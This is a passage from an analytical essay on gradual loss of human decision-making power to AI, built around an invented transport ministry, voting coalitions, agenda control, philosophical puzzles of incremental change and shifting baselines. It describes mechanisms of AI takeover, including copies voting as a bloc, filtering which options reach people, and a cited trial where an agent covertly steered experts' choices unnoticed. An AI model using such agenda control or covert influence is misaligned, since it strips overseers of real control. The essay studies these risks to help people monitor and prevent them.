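|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If AI holds *k* of the five seats, people can form a majority without it in C(5 − *k*, 3) ways. That is 10 ways when AI holds no seats, 4 when it holds one, 1 when it holds two and 0 when it holds three. The third AI seat matters most in practice. When AI holds two seats, the three human members can still pass a program that both AI members oppose if they all agree. When AI holds three, people need at least one AI vote to pass anything, and the AI members can outvote them.

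The average number of people in a minimal majority falls much more evenly, from 3 to 2.4 to 1.8 to 1.2. An advisor that reported this average would accurately describe a steady decline, while one that reported the count of all-human majorities would say, also accurately, that the first AI seat had removed 60 percent of them. The count is also a poor guide for large bodies. In a parliament of 101 members where AI systems held ten seats, only about one minimal majority in 1,900 would consist entirely of people, yet the 91 human members could still win any vote on their own. A parliament needs to know how many more seats people could lose and still win alone, which here is 40.

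The committee's composition also may not show how its members behave. Suppose two of the five members are copies of one AI model and always vote alike. The three people can vote yes or no in eight different patterns. In six of these the people disagree, and the AI pair decides the outcome. The pair loses only when all three people vote against it. Each person would cast the deciding vote in a quarter of all possible voting patterns, compared with three-eighths if all five members voted independently.

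### Three routes to the same loss

Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three ways in which AI can erode collective human agency. The committee has so far shown what they call AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power and so change who makes up the decisive groups. In a real ministry, this might never appear in a statute. A rule that no project may proceed if the system scores its safety below a certain level gives the system a veto, even though no one has appointed it to a position.

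Human disenfranchisement, by contrast, reduces the number of people who take part in a decision. If the ministry abolished two of the five seats and gave none to AI, the remaining three members could form three minimal majorities of two. The composition of these majorities would still be entirely human, but their size would fall from three to two. Efficiency drives often have this effect, as when a file that once needed agreement from the engineering, finance and legal divisions now needs one signature because software does the other checks.

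In agenda control, an AI system decides which options reach the human decision-makers, without interfering with the votes. Boudreaux, interviewed for RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), called agenda control the most subtle of the mechanisms and practically invisible, since people never learn of the options the AI left out.

The invented committee shows how much power this can confer. This time, people again hold all five seats, and they must choose among a railway, a road and a bus network. Two members prefer the railway, then the road, then the buses. Two others prefer the road, then the buses, then the railway. The fifth prefers the buses, then the railway, then the road. In head-to-head votes, the railway beats the road by three to two, the road beats the buses by four to one, and the buses beat the railway by three to two. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles of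 majority preference in the eighteenth century.

An AI system that chooses which two of these projects the committee votes on therefore chooses the winner. The railway wins if the system leaves out the buses, the road wins if it leaves out the railway, and the buses win if it leaves out the road. All ten minimal majorities still consist of people, who debate the projects and count the votes correctly, so any measure based on seats and coalitions would show complete human influence. The system can determine the result without aiming for a particular project, for example by filtering out the most expensive proposal.

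Exact circles of this kind may be uncommon, but agenda control does not need them. All five members might have preferred a tram that never reached the list. Kim and colleagues trace this idea to Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued in 1962 that power includes the ability to limit what others can consider. Human civil servants draw up shortlists too, and ministers have long complained about it, so the influence lost to AI is the difference between the system's shortlist and the one civil servants would have made. The ministry can measure that difference only if somebody occasionally makes a shortlist without the system. A team could do this for a few files each year and record how often its list contained a project that the committee preferred to anything the system had offered.

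### The end state and the way back

The formal end point of Moon and Boudreaux's model is the "terminal state", in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They suggest using it as a monitoring target to track how far a trend is from irreversibility.

The five-seat committee never reaches that state as long as each seat counts as a separate member. Even with AI in every seat, ten different three-seat majorities could form. If the AI members are copies that always vote together, the committee reaches the terminal state when AI takes the third seat, because the three copies then act as one coalition and nobody can win without them. An advisor measuring the distance to the terminal state would have to know which systems are independent of one another, and a list of members wouldn't show this. A jury that must be unanimous also fits the description, since its only minimal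 coalition is the whole jury. Nobody would call that disempowerment, so the measure also has to account for the coalition's size and composition.

Boudreaux gave RAND several reasons why people might be unable to leave such a state. AI systems would be in control and would have to decide to hand power back. People might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from all the decision processes that used it would be costly and complicated. The model represents the first reason well. If the road committee votes on its own membership, four people can remove a single AI member with a vote to spare. With two AI members, the three people must vote unanimously to remove one. With three, the two people need an AI vote. Parliament could still step in, provided that its own majorities depend less on AI votes.

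Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations also measure reversibility capacity, which is whether they could restore human decision-making if the loss accelerated, because counting seats does not show whether people would still have the skills. Restoring it takes people with the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and working arrangements for deliberation. Writing one file in twenty by hand would both maintain and test this capacity. A committee with five human seats but no member who could judge a bridge program would score badly on reversibility capacity despite a perfect score on every coalition metric.

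They also suggest minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes matters such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. For example, a rule could require every winning majority on the committee to include at least two people. With two people and three AI members, only three of the ten minimal majorities would remain valid, each containing both people and one AI member. The people could then block any program, but they would still need an AI member's vote to pass one. A participation rule can therefore preserve people's veto without preserving their power to propose.

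The model is most useful for bodies with clear members and voting rules. It is much harder to apply to a market or a culture, where nobody can list everyone who helps decide, for example, what music people listen to. Even in the transport ministry, much of the work is deciding whether a system that ranks files counts as a member of the committee, its secretary or a tool, and people with a stake in the answer will disagree.

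### Testing whose preferences count

Boudreaux proposed some simpler signs to RAND: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI system's authority is. He put most weight on the trend, because each delegation can make sense on its own. The ministry could record all three signs cheaply from its first year. How long it would need to do so before a trend stood out from ordinary variation is a separate statistical question.

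A low override rate can mean that a system has learned what officials want or that its users have given up, which is why the rate alone could not distinguish the two ministries that both rejected one file in a hundred. Telling these cases apart requires changing the recommendation and seeing whether the decision changes too.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomized trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellows program. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what. Each participant analyzed data with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. The final recommendation and four analytical decisions along the way each had two defensible answers. For each of the five, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favor. The agent made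 the best honest case for that answer, and the participants did not know about the coin flips.

On the analytical decisions, participants took the side the agent favored 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They chose a given answer about 86 percent of the time when the agent favored it and about 14 percent when the agent favored the other. The difference, 72 percentage points, is a direct estimate of the agent's causal influence. It would have been zero if the agent's leaning had made no difference and 100 if the agent had determined every choice. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

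The participants' own accounts gave little sign of this. They correctly recalled most of what they had decided, yet over half felt that the final recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. If experts can lose this much control over a decision without noticing, an advisor would learn very little about how much control officials had by asking them how much they felt.

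The trial was small, and it tested decisions where either answer was reasonable. Accepting a colleague's suggestion is sensible when the choice matters little, and a persuasive human colleague might have swayed the participants almost as strongly. The trial does not show that they would have accepted a bad answer as readily. It is useful for measurement mostly because a ministry could copy its method. In a sample of files where two projects are about equally good, the system could randomly choose which one to rank first, and the ministry could count how often officials picked that project. Officials would have to know that such tests occur, which might make them more careful than usual. No responsible minister would randomize the ranking when one of the bridges is unsafe, so the test could not cover the most important decisions.

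### What the usage records leave out

Most available numbers on delegation come from records of conversations with AI assistants. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, used 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website, sampled at random from two weeks in April and May 2026. An AI tool classified the conversations, so the researchers saw only aggregate results. Among other things, the tool rated human agency on a five-level scale, from AI acting alone to complete human control.

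The researchers classified 72 percent of conversations as ones where a person leads and the AI assists, and 18.2 percent as ones where the AI acts with little or no human input. The split depended heavily on the task. The AI did most of the work in 58.7 percent of conversations about making presentations and 53.3 percent of those about converting documents, where mistakes are easy to catch. Even so, among conversations with a task that could be classified, 44 percent were consequential, meaning, for example, that the work affected outsiders or was hard to undo, and another 12 percent were high-stakes. In legal and financial guidance, about 24 percent were high-stakes.

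People also paid more attention when more was at stake. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the lowest-stakes ones, and 13 percent of users accepted the output unchanged, compared with 21 percent. These results are evidence against the view that the public already defers to machines on everything important.

Ratings on the scale are less informative about causal influence because they record who drives the conversation. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the experts drove their conversations, but the agent's leanings determined most of the analysis. The same may be true in the Stanford study, where most users gave vague, high-level goals and 41 percent made their requests all at once without breaking the task into steps. A person who asks for a strategy in one sentence and then spends ten turns adjusting the wording is leading the conversation but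 following the AI on the strategy itself.

The labels may also be inaccurate. Shao and colleagues tested each category on ten conversations from a public collection, where the AI model at first agreed with human judges only 56 percent of the time. They rewrote the instructions until agreement reached 100 percent, but a model tuned repeatedly to match ten examples may do worse on the next quarter of a million conversations. They also could not inspect individual conversations, and their two weeks of data show a level but no trend.

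The sample's largest gap is that it covers the chat website but leaves out Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, in which an AI system carries out longer tasks by itself. As people delegate more, work tends to move from chat to such products, which can make the proportion of tasks led by people rise in chat while it falls overall. Suppose that people do 100 tasks in chat and lead 72 of them. A year later they hand 40 of the tasks to agents, including most of those the AI already led, and they lead 54 of the 60 left in chat. The proportion led by people in chat has risen from 72 to 90 percent, but if the agents handle the other 40 alone, the proportion over all tasks has fallen from 72 to 54 percent.

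The Anthropic Economic Index divides conversations into automation, in which the AI completes a task with little human involvement, and augmentation, in which the person works with it. The first edition, in February 2025, classified 43 percent as automation and 57 percent as augmentation. The September edition reported that the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task had risen from 27 to 39 percent in about eight months. Among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, 77 percent of use was automation. These figures describe one company's customers, but the contrast between website and business use suggests that a sample of chats can miss much of the automation.

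The difference between the 43 percent of 2025 and Stanford's 18.2 percent of 2026 does not show that people were taking back control, because the two studies sort conversations by different definitions. An advisor could create an apparent rise or fall by switching definitions. Only a series that keeps the same definitions for years can show whether the share is rising or falling.

User satisfaction would be an even worse guide. *Who's in Charge?* examined about 1.5 million conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions, and found severe potential in fewer than one in a thousand. Users tended to rate conversations with more of this potential more favorably, so a company that tracked only approval would mistake the problem for success.

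### An index of power

To cover more than a single service or a single number, Kim and colleagues proposed an AI Power Disparity Index at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics. It would combine several dimensions of power among groups with a stake in AI, including technology companies, governments and civil society. The dimensions include the bases of power, the means of using it, its scope and its degree. They cite the Human Development Index as a model because it drew policymakers' attention beyond income. They follow a handbook on composite indices that lists ten steps, from building a theoretical framework through choosing data to weighting and presenting the results. Their paper concentrates on the framework, and they propose that a panel of experts and affected groups work out the rest over several rounds.

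The index would measure the power that groups of people hold over one another, and Kim and colleagues deliberately leave out the power of algorithms themselves. If AI let a few companies dominate everyone else, a good version of the index should register it. But if companies and governments all stopped making their own decisions and merely approved what their AI systems proposed, the balance of power among them might not change, and the index would not measure the influence they had all lost.

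Combining the dimensions into one score could also hide a loss of influence, and Kim and colleagues warn against treating power as a single number. Suppose someone scored the transport ministry out of 100 on each sense of influence and took the average. In year one, formal control might score 100, causal influence 90 and benefit to passengers 50, for an average of 80. By year ten, officials still sign everything and the trains are much better, but the officials' preferences hardly matter. The scores are now 100, 50 and 90, and the average is still 80. Readers could see that the officials' causal influence had fallen by almost half only if the ministry published the three scores separately.

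## Small steps that each look harmless, and the missing threshold

Suppose the ministry does publish its three scores separately. The officials' causal influence falls from 90 to 50 between year one and year ten, or four to five points a year. Each year the minister looks at the latest drop, sees that files are moving faster, and sensibly leaves the system alone. By year ten she has accepted a 40-point loss that she would have refused if someone had proposed it in year one.

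Let *S*<sub>1</sub> to *S*<sub>10</sub> be the states of the ministry in ten successive years. Each state is acceptable when the minister compares it with the one before, but *S*<sub>10</sub> is unacceptable when she compares it with *S*<sub>1</sub>. An advisor that looks for the year in which things went wrong may not find one, but it doesn't follow that no advisor could have warned her.

### The railway nobody voted to close

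The economist Alfred Kahn's *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966) describes how a series of choices can add up to a result nobody wanted. His example, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells, is the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only way into town that was reliable in all weather. In good weather, many people drove, flew or took the bus instead. The railway lost too much revenue to continue and closed the line in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay.

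The railway had to decide about the whole line, but each traveler had decided about only one trip. Kahn argued that because each choice covers so little, customers can end up with a result they would never have voted for. To use invented numbers, if 2,000 residents would each have paid $20 a year to be sure of a train in a blizzard, their $40,000 would have covered an annual loss of $30,000. But the railway sold tickets for journeys and had no way to collect that money.

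Similarly, an official at the ministry who approves a file unread is deciding how to spend three hours of her own week. Together, these approvals will determine whether, in year ten, the ministry still employs people who can read such files, but nobody makes that decision.

An advisor could have helped in Ithaca. The railway would end the service once its losses passed a certain threshold, and anyone with the passenger counts could have estimated when that would happen. The travelers had no one to ask them whether they wanted to keep the line. Even with a warning, they would have needed a way to pay for the line together, but that is a separate problem from recognizing the danger in time.

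### Where does control end?

It is harder to say when officials have lost control than when a railway has closed. Suppose the ministry handles 1,000 files a year and control depends only on how many of them officials read. Officials who read all 1,000 are in control. One file seems too few to make the difference, so officials who read 999 are also in control, and so are those who read 998. Repeating this step 1,000 times leads to the absurd conclusion that officials who read nothing are still in control. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because the ancient version removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time.

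Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), argues that one of the steps is false. On his view, there is an exact boundary, so that officials are in control at, say, 412 files but not at 411. Nobody knows the number, because the meaning of "in control" depends in a complicated way on how millions of people use the words. If people had used the words slightly differently, the boundary would have been 409, and an official who believed it was 412 would still have believed that. Even if her belief is correct, it is correct only by luck, so it isn't knowledge.

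To find the threshold, a superhuman advisor would have to work out how people's usage fixes the meaning of the word "control". Counting the files perfectly would not help, because nobody was unsure about the count. Williamson attributes our ignorance of the threshold to the limits of human minds, so a better mind might manage it. But a minister told that control ends at file 412 could not check the claim, and hardly anything she cares about would change at that file.

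Supervaluationists, following the philosopher Kit Fine, deny that there is a hidden number. They hold that people could make a vague phrase precise in many acceptable ways, and that a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose any cutoff between 100 and 600 files would be acceptable. Officials who read 700 files are in control, officials who read 50 are not, and it is neither true nor false that officials who read 300 are in control. An advisor could tell the minister that the ministry will enter this unclear range in year five and fall below it in year eight. That is useful even though the edges of the range are vague too, since nothing special happens at 600 files.

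On degree theories, truth comes in degrees. If officials read 350 of 1,000 files, the claim that they are in control might be 0.35 true, and each step of the argument would be 0.999 true. Dorothy Edgington, who defends a theory of this kind, holds that the conclusion of a valid argument can fall short of full truth by as much as the sum of its premises' shortfalls. Each step falls short by 0.001, so a thousand steps can lead from a complete truth to a complete falsehood. An advisor could report each year how true the claim of control is, though the scale would be as open to dispute as any other index of influence.

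On all three accounts, officials who read 50 files are not in control, and reading fewer files means having less control. A capable advisor could know both things and warn people even though no boundary is known, but it could not honestly name the exact file or month at which control ends.

The point of no return depends far less on what anyone means by "control." In the ministry, it depends on when the last people who can train successors retire, which an advisor can forecast with the usual errors. The idea of a "realistic cost" is still somewhat vague, but this is unlikely to move the date by many years. The end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model is even more precisely defined, because voting rules are exact.

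### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), by the philosopher Warren Quinn, describes a person who knows everything relevant and still seems to go wrong. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he can turn it up one setting and collect $10,000, or leave it where it is. He can never turn it back.

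The current rises so little at each setting that he cannot feel the difference between neighboring settings. At the start of every week he may try any settings he likes before the dial returns to its place, so he knows exactly what lies ahead. At every setting he has a good reason to go up by one, since he will feel no worse and have $10,000 more. After a thousand weeks, or about nineteen years, he has $10 million and is in so much constant pain that he would give it all back to switch the device off. He prefers each setting to the one below it, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000.

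Quinn wrote of the self-torturer that "most of us are like him in one way or another," and gave overeating, smoking and idleness as examples (quoted in Futility Closet, *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2013).

An obvious reply is that some of the steps must be bad bargains. If the man would pay $15 million to escape the pain at the top, the average step gives him $10,000 for pain he would pay $15,000 to avoid. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a philosophical blog post, supports this reply by treating the interest in avoiding pain as a matter of degree rather than a vague goal. An advisor who accepted the reply could put a price on the pain each step adds and object when that price was too high.

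Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, resist it with the case of Barry, who has mild chronic back pain. Trustworthy scientists offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Barry would be foolish to refuse, whatever his present level of pain. Since each such step is worth taking on its own, they conclude that a whole pattern of choices can be irrational even though no single choice in it is.

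Tenenbaum and Raffman also claim that the puzzle does not rest on the sorites paradox. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that they fail to show this. The dispute matters much more for the theory of rational choice than for an advisor, which could tell the man that he will regret setting 1,000 whichever side is right.

His free trials matter more, because he can feel setting 1,000 before he takes the first dollar. The transport ministry cannot try out year ten in advance, so its advisor would have to rely on forecasts or on the experience of another ministry that has already gone further.

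### Judging the whole series

Stephen White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, argues that the self-torturer goes wrong by comparing each setting only with the one just below it, when he should compare it with every earlier setting at which he could have stopped.

White adopts a procedure from the philosopher Erik Carlson for choosing where to stop. If the man can always tell which of two settings he prefers, he should plan to stop at the highest one that he prefers to every lower one. If he can't always tell, he should look at a coarser series, such as every 50th setting. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting in that series, but at 350 would definitely rather have stopped earlier, he should plan to stop at 300. He doesn't need to know where between 300 and 350 his preference changed, and it doesn't matter whether an exact point exists, so the method works on all three accounts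 of vagueness.

An advisor could do the same for the ministry by comparing years one, four, seven and ten. Suppose the minister is happy with year four, when officials still reject the system's first choice in one case out of five, and clearly prefers it to the forecast for year seven, when few officials will know the files. The advisor can then recommend stopping at year four. With the response times of the earlier example, a useful warning had to arrive early in year six, so three-year intervals are just short enough. Comparing only years one and ten would have shown the danger but not when to stop.

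White goes further and argues that the man should stop at such a point even if he never made a plan. He should not take a step now if it would have been unreasonable to plan it at the outset. But the rule applies only if he could have foreseen his circumstances at the outset and nothing relevant has since changed in a way he could not have foreseen. The self-torturer meets these conditions because the puzzle is set up that way. A minister who adopted an AI system in year one probably could not foresee what its successors would do in year six, so she can fairly say that any plan she had made then would have been for a weaker system. An advisor that forecasts well could help her plan further ahead, but the rule's usefulness would then depend mostly on the quality of those forecasts.

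### Stopping points that have to bind

Quinn's own solution was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. He held that a strategy "still binds" when the moment arrives if it correctly anticipated all the facts. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what happens if a woman who planned to stop at setting 25 gets there, decides to go to 26, and then stops. She has more money, feels no different, and finds the result acceptable, so it is hard to say what she did wrong.

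The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that she should expect to regret abandoning her plan, because she would then have little reason to think she would keep another, and she would continue to the top. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person can stop later, well before the pain becomes unbearable. For example, people who browse the internet during a working afternoon usually stop in time to finish a memo, even if they set no exact time to stop.

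Their reply is convincing for one person with a memo and a clock. It is less convincing for a ministry, where each minister serves for a few years and then hands the decision to someone who didn't make the plan. Bratman's prediction may therefore suit institutions better than individuals. Suppose the ministry resolves in year one that officials will always read at least 300 files a year. By year seven they are down to 300, and a new minister asks whether reading 299 would do any harm. It would not. Everyone in the room knows her predecessor could just as well have chosen 280, and the treasury would like the savings.

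A limit on embryo research shows how a fixed threshold can last and how it comes under pressure. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than fourteen days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. For about 25 years the limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory that long. In 2016 two laboratories came close to fourteen days, and scientists soon began to ask for a longer limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took longer cultures off its list of prohibited work and recommended that reviewers judge them case by case. The fourteen-day limit remained in British law, which only Parliament could change, after the professional guideline had dropped it.

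Warnock's committee also had a reason for its number, since a structure that marks the start of an individual body appears at about day fifteen. An advisor could look for a similar reason. If the ministry needs five people who can check a bridge program, and each has to work through 60 files a year to stay competent, then officials must read at least 300 files a year. A new minister may dispute the five or the 60, but she cannot call the 300 arbitrary.

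### Warning by degree

An advisor can also report how far things have gone without naming a stopping point. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy in which the self-torturer tries the settings many times in random order and describes each one in words. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and the next one 96 percent. The difference is too small for him to feel on any single occasion, but it appears in how often he uses the description.

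If the ministry repeated the test with planted errors every year, it would have a similar record. Officials might find 64 errors out of 100 in one year and 61 in the next, and nobody would feel any less competent. The minister could then weigh the decline in skill against each year's savings. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, not about what he would call the setting on other occasions. The objection is weaker for a ministry, because a missed error in a bridge program matters whether or not anyone feels it.

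Sometimes each step carries the same risk, so there is no increase to record. Tenenbaum and Raffman consider a smoker whose every cigarette has the same tiny chance of starting a cancer. Delegation might be like this. If each of a hundred transfers of authority carried an independent 1 percent chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. An advisor that assessed each transfer separately would correctly report a 1 percent risk each time, but the minister would also need to know the cumulative risk.

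Reports of this kind still leave the minister to decide what level is too low. To give a specific warning, the advisor has to name a level and defend it as it would any other stopping point.

The way people phrase their questions may be a greater obstacle than vagueness. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets all the earlier steps and has no reason to expect more. He seems rational to take the money for each small increase in pain, although he ends in agony. An official who asks in a fresh conversation whether she can safely approve file 731 unread puts the advisor in a similar position, because it doesn't know about the other 730 files unless someone has told it. It can truthfully say yes, but if it gives everyone in the building the same answer, it will have approved the whole series without considering the series as a whole.

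A better advisor would ask whether the choice will recur. It could not ask this every time, because almost any act belongs to some series that would end badly. White begins with the doughnut shop he passes on his way to the train, where buying one doughnut never matters but buying one every day would. People would soon stop listening to an advisor that objected to the first doughnut, the first unread file and the first late night. The advisor has to know which series are likely to continue, and for the ministry it could learn this from approval records if it had access to them. The minister could also ask the larger question herself once a year, when she sets the budget.

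### Accumulation and the frog

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's capacity to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, mass surveillance, security failures and the displacement of workers, which researchers usually treat as ethical problems separate from existential risk.

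Kulveit and colleagues allow that people could lose their influence without any collapse, while she expects a crash, possibly after a modest shock that a healthier society would have survived. The crash would be unmistakable, but the advisor would have to give its warning earlier, while each harm still looked manageable. It probably could not predict the trigger, but it might be able to measure society's weakness, for instance by checking whether the ministry can still run for a week with its system off.

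Kasirzadeh writes of "critical thresholds" that the build-up crosses. She suggests setting them by combining risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and continuous monitoring, and leaves the actual values to other work. There is hardly any precedent for AI, so the advisor would have to rely on the other three.

She compares the process to the story of the frog that stays in slowly heating water until it boils. Zoologists say that real frogs jump out, and Jedlička (2026) thinks in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would too.

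### Would the slide be silent?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing societies that slide toward disaster without serious opposition. He argues that in their accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI, and opponents of AI have tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Jedlička expects people whose living depends on AI to form one bloc and people it has displaced to form another. Institutions also differ, so Europe, China and the United States are unlikely to follow the same path at the same speed.

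If he is right, the missing threshold matters much less. A strike or an election happens on a particular date and forces politicians to discuss what had been routine. Warnings would also come from many people at once. An AI advisor could point to the unrest as evidence, and a minister who had ignored a three-point fall in test scores might listen once people were protesting.

A warning could also look mistaken because people responded to it. Jedlička describes how people who expect a drastic change may act in ways that prevent it. For example, if an advisor predicts a shortage of engineers and a ministry prevents it by hiring more, a skeptic can say the advisor was wrong.

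But most of Jedlička's historical examples are about work. The machine-breakers wanted their wages and trades, and few people have rioted because officials stopped reviewing cases themselves. Conflict over AI might therefore flare up over jobs while decision-making shifted to AI with little notice. Jedlička partly accepts this. He writes that some risks may become clear only once they are deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels and climate change. He can also imagine events following the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupts with little warning, which would be too late if the point of no return had already passed.

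People sometimes revolt against decisions made by machines. In August 2020, with schools closed by the pandemic, the English exam regulator used a statistical model to set final school grades, lowering nearly 40 percent of the grades teachers had proposed. Students protested, and the government dropped the model four days after publishing the results. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud over many years, partly using a system that scored them for risk. The Dutch government resigned over the affair only in January 2021. The English students had all received their grades on the same morning and could see what they had lost, whereas the Dutch parents received their letters separately, and many thought for years that they were the only ones.

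The transport ministry resembles the Dutch case, but it might draw even fewer complaints, since nobody gets an accusing letter. Applicants get their permits sooner, and officials who have stopped reading files finish work earlier. The people who lose their jobs have the clearest grievance, and they can organize. American screenwriters won limits on how studios may use AI as well as better pay, so a dispute over jobs can protect human judgment.

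A strike threat can also speed up the loss of people who can check the system's work. Suppose the ministry's union threatens to strike over the bridge division and wins generous early retirement for everyone whose work the system has taken over. The union calls off the strike, and the newspapers report a victory. The five people who could still check a bridge program leave in year five, several years sooner than they would have without the deal.

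## How the sense of what is normal shifts, in people and in AI systems

Engineers who join the bridge division after those five people leave will never have seen anyone check a program without the system. They will compare the ministry with how it was when they joined, so nothing will seem to be missing. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described the same pattern in his own profession in a short 1995 essay. He wrote that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures later losses from there. By the time the next generation takes over, there are fewer fish, so its starting point is lower. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome and feared that it would lead officials to set recovery targets based on already depleted stocks.

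A shifting baseline is therefore a change in what people take as normal, so that they judge loss against an already reduced state. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions to Scotland* distinguishes two forms. In generational amnesia, younger and older people perceive change differently, as with the new engineers. In personal amnesia, one person's sense of change does not match what actually happened. An example is an official who has worked at the ministry since year one and mistakenly believes she always approved most files unread. Veterans can correct the new engineers, but when a veteran's own memory has shifted, correcting it takes a written record.

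### What older people remember

Marine scientists measured the generational form of this shift in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over about sixty years. In a study published in 2005, they surveyed 108 fishers from three generations. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. Old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, although people who had caught them were still alive.

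Part of this gap would appear even if the sea had never changed, because someone who has fished for forty years has had more days to set a record, and more time to see a site fail, than someone who has fished for five. But extra days at sea could hardly produce a 25-fold difference in the best catch.

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* collected 77 measures of how people perceive changes in their environment, from the size of fish to rainfall. One age group clearly had the higher baseline in 64 of them, and it was the older group in 55 of those. The paper lists memory as a possible source of bias, because older people may remember a better past than they really had.

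Conservation professionals seem less prone to the problem. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* found that, for each of six bird species, managers' experience made no significant difference to how many birds they thought there were, what they thought the past maximum was, or how many they thought there should be. Its statistical analysis suggested that a larger sample would at best have revealed a small effect. One possible explanation is that British volunteers have counted birds for decades, so managers can look up past numbers instead of relying on memory.

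### How fast normal moves

A person's own sense of what is normal can shift within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of posts about the weather with how far the temperature was from the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year.

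People commented more when the weather was unusual. But after a county had the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, people no longer remarked on it. They stopped commenting on unusual heat even sooner, although that estimate was less precise. Moore and colleagues concluded that people's sense of normal weather comes from what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

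They then measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped remarking on the weather, but it still bothered them. An advisor that relied on complaints would have reported an improvement that had not happened. However, Twitter users are not representative of the public, and someone who no longer posts about a hot March may still know that it is hotter than the ones she grew up with.

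A baseline that trails a few years behind can make a growing loss look constant. Suppose the ministry's score for causal influence starts at 90 and falls by four points a year, so that after *t* years it is 90 − 4*t*. Officials compare each year's score with the average score from two to eight years before. That average equals the score five years earlier, 90 − 4(*t* − 5), so they always perceive a loss of 4 × 5 = 20 points, even though the true loss is 40 points after ten years and 80 after twenty.

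Moore and colleagues found much the same when they applied their estimates to climate projections for the rest of the century, assuming high emissions. The United States became much hotter than a fixed 1981–2010 baseline, but with the moving baseline, the typical year was only slightly warmer than people expected, and 26 percent of years were cooler.

Frogs do not stay in slowly heated water, though writers often use that story to illustrate this shift in what seems normal, as Mongabay's *Study finds people quickly shrug off extreme weather as normal* (2019) did in its report on the Twitter research. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a frog stayed in slowly warming water if he had removed its brain, while an intact frog tried to escape at about 25°C. A few later experimenters claimed that intact frogs would also stay if the water warmed slowly enough. Victor Hutchison,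 a zoologist who studied amphibians' heat tolerance, called the legend entirely incorrect in 2002. When researchers warm the water by about one degree Celsius a minute, a frog becomes increasingly active and jumps out if the container allows it.

The story is also wrong about the people in the Twitter research. They felt the extremes as much as ever but no longer found them unusual. For the ministry, this suggests that an advisor should ask officials what they can do and how the work is going, rather than whether anything seems odd.

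### Stretching a concept

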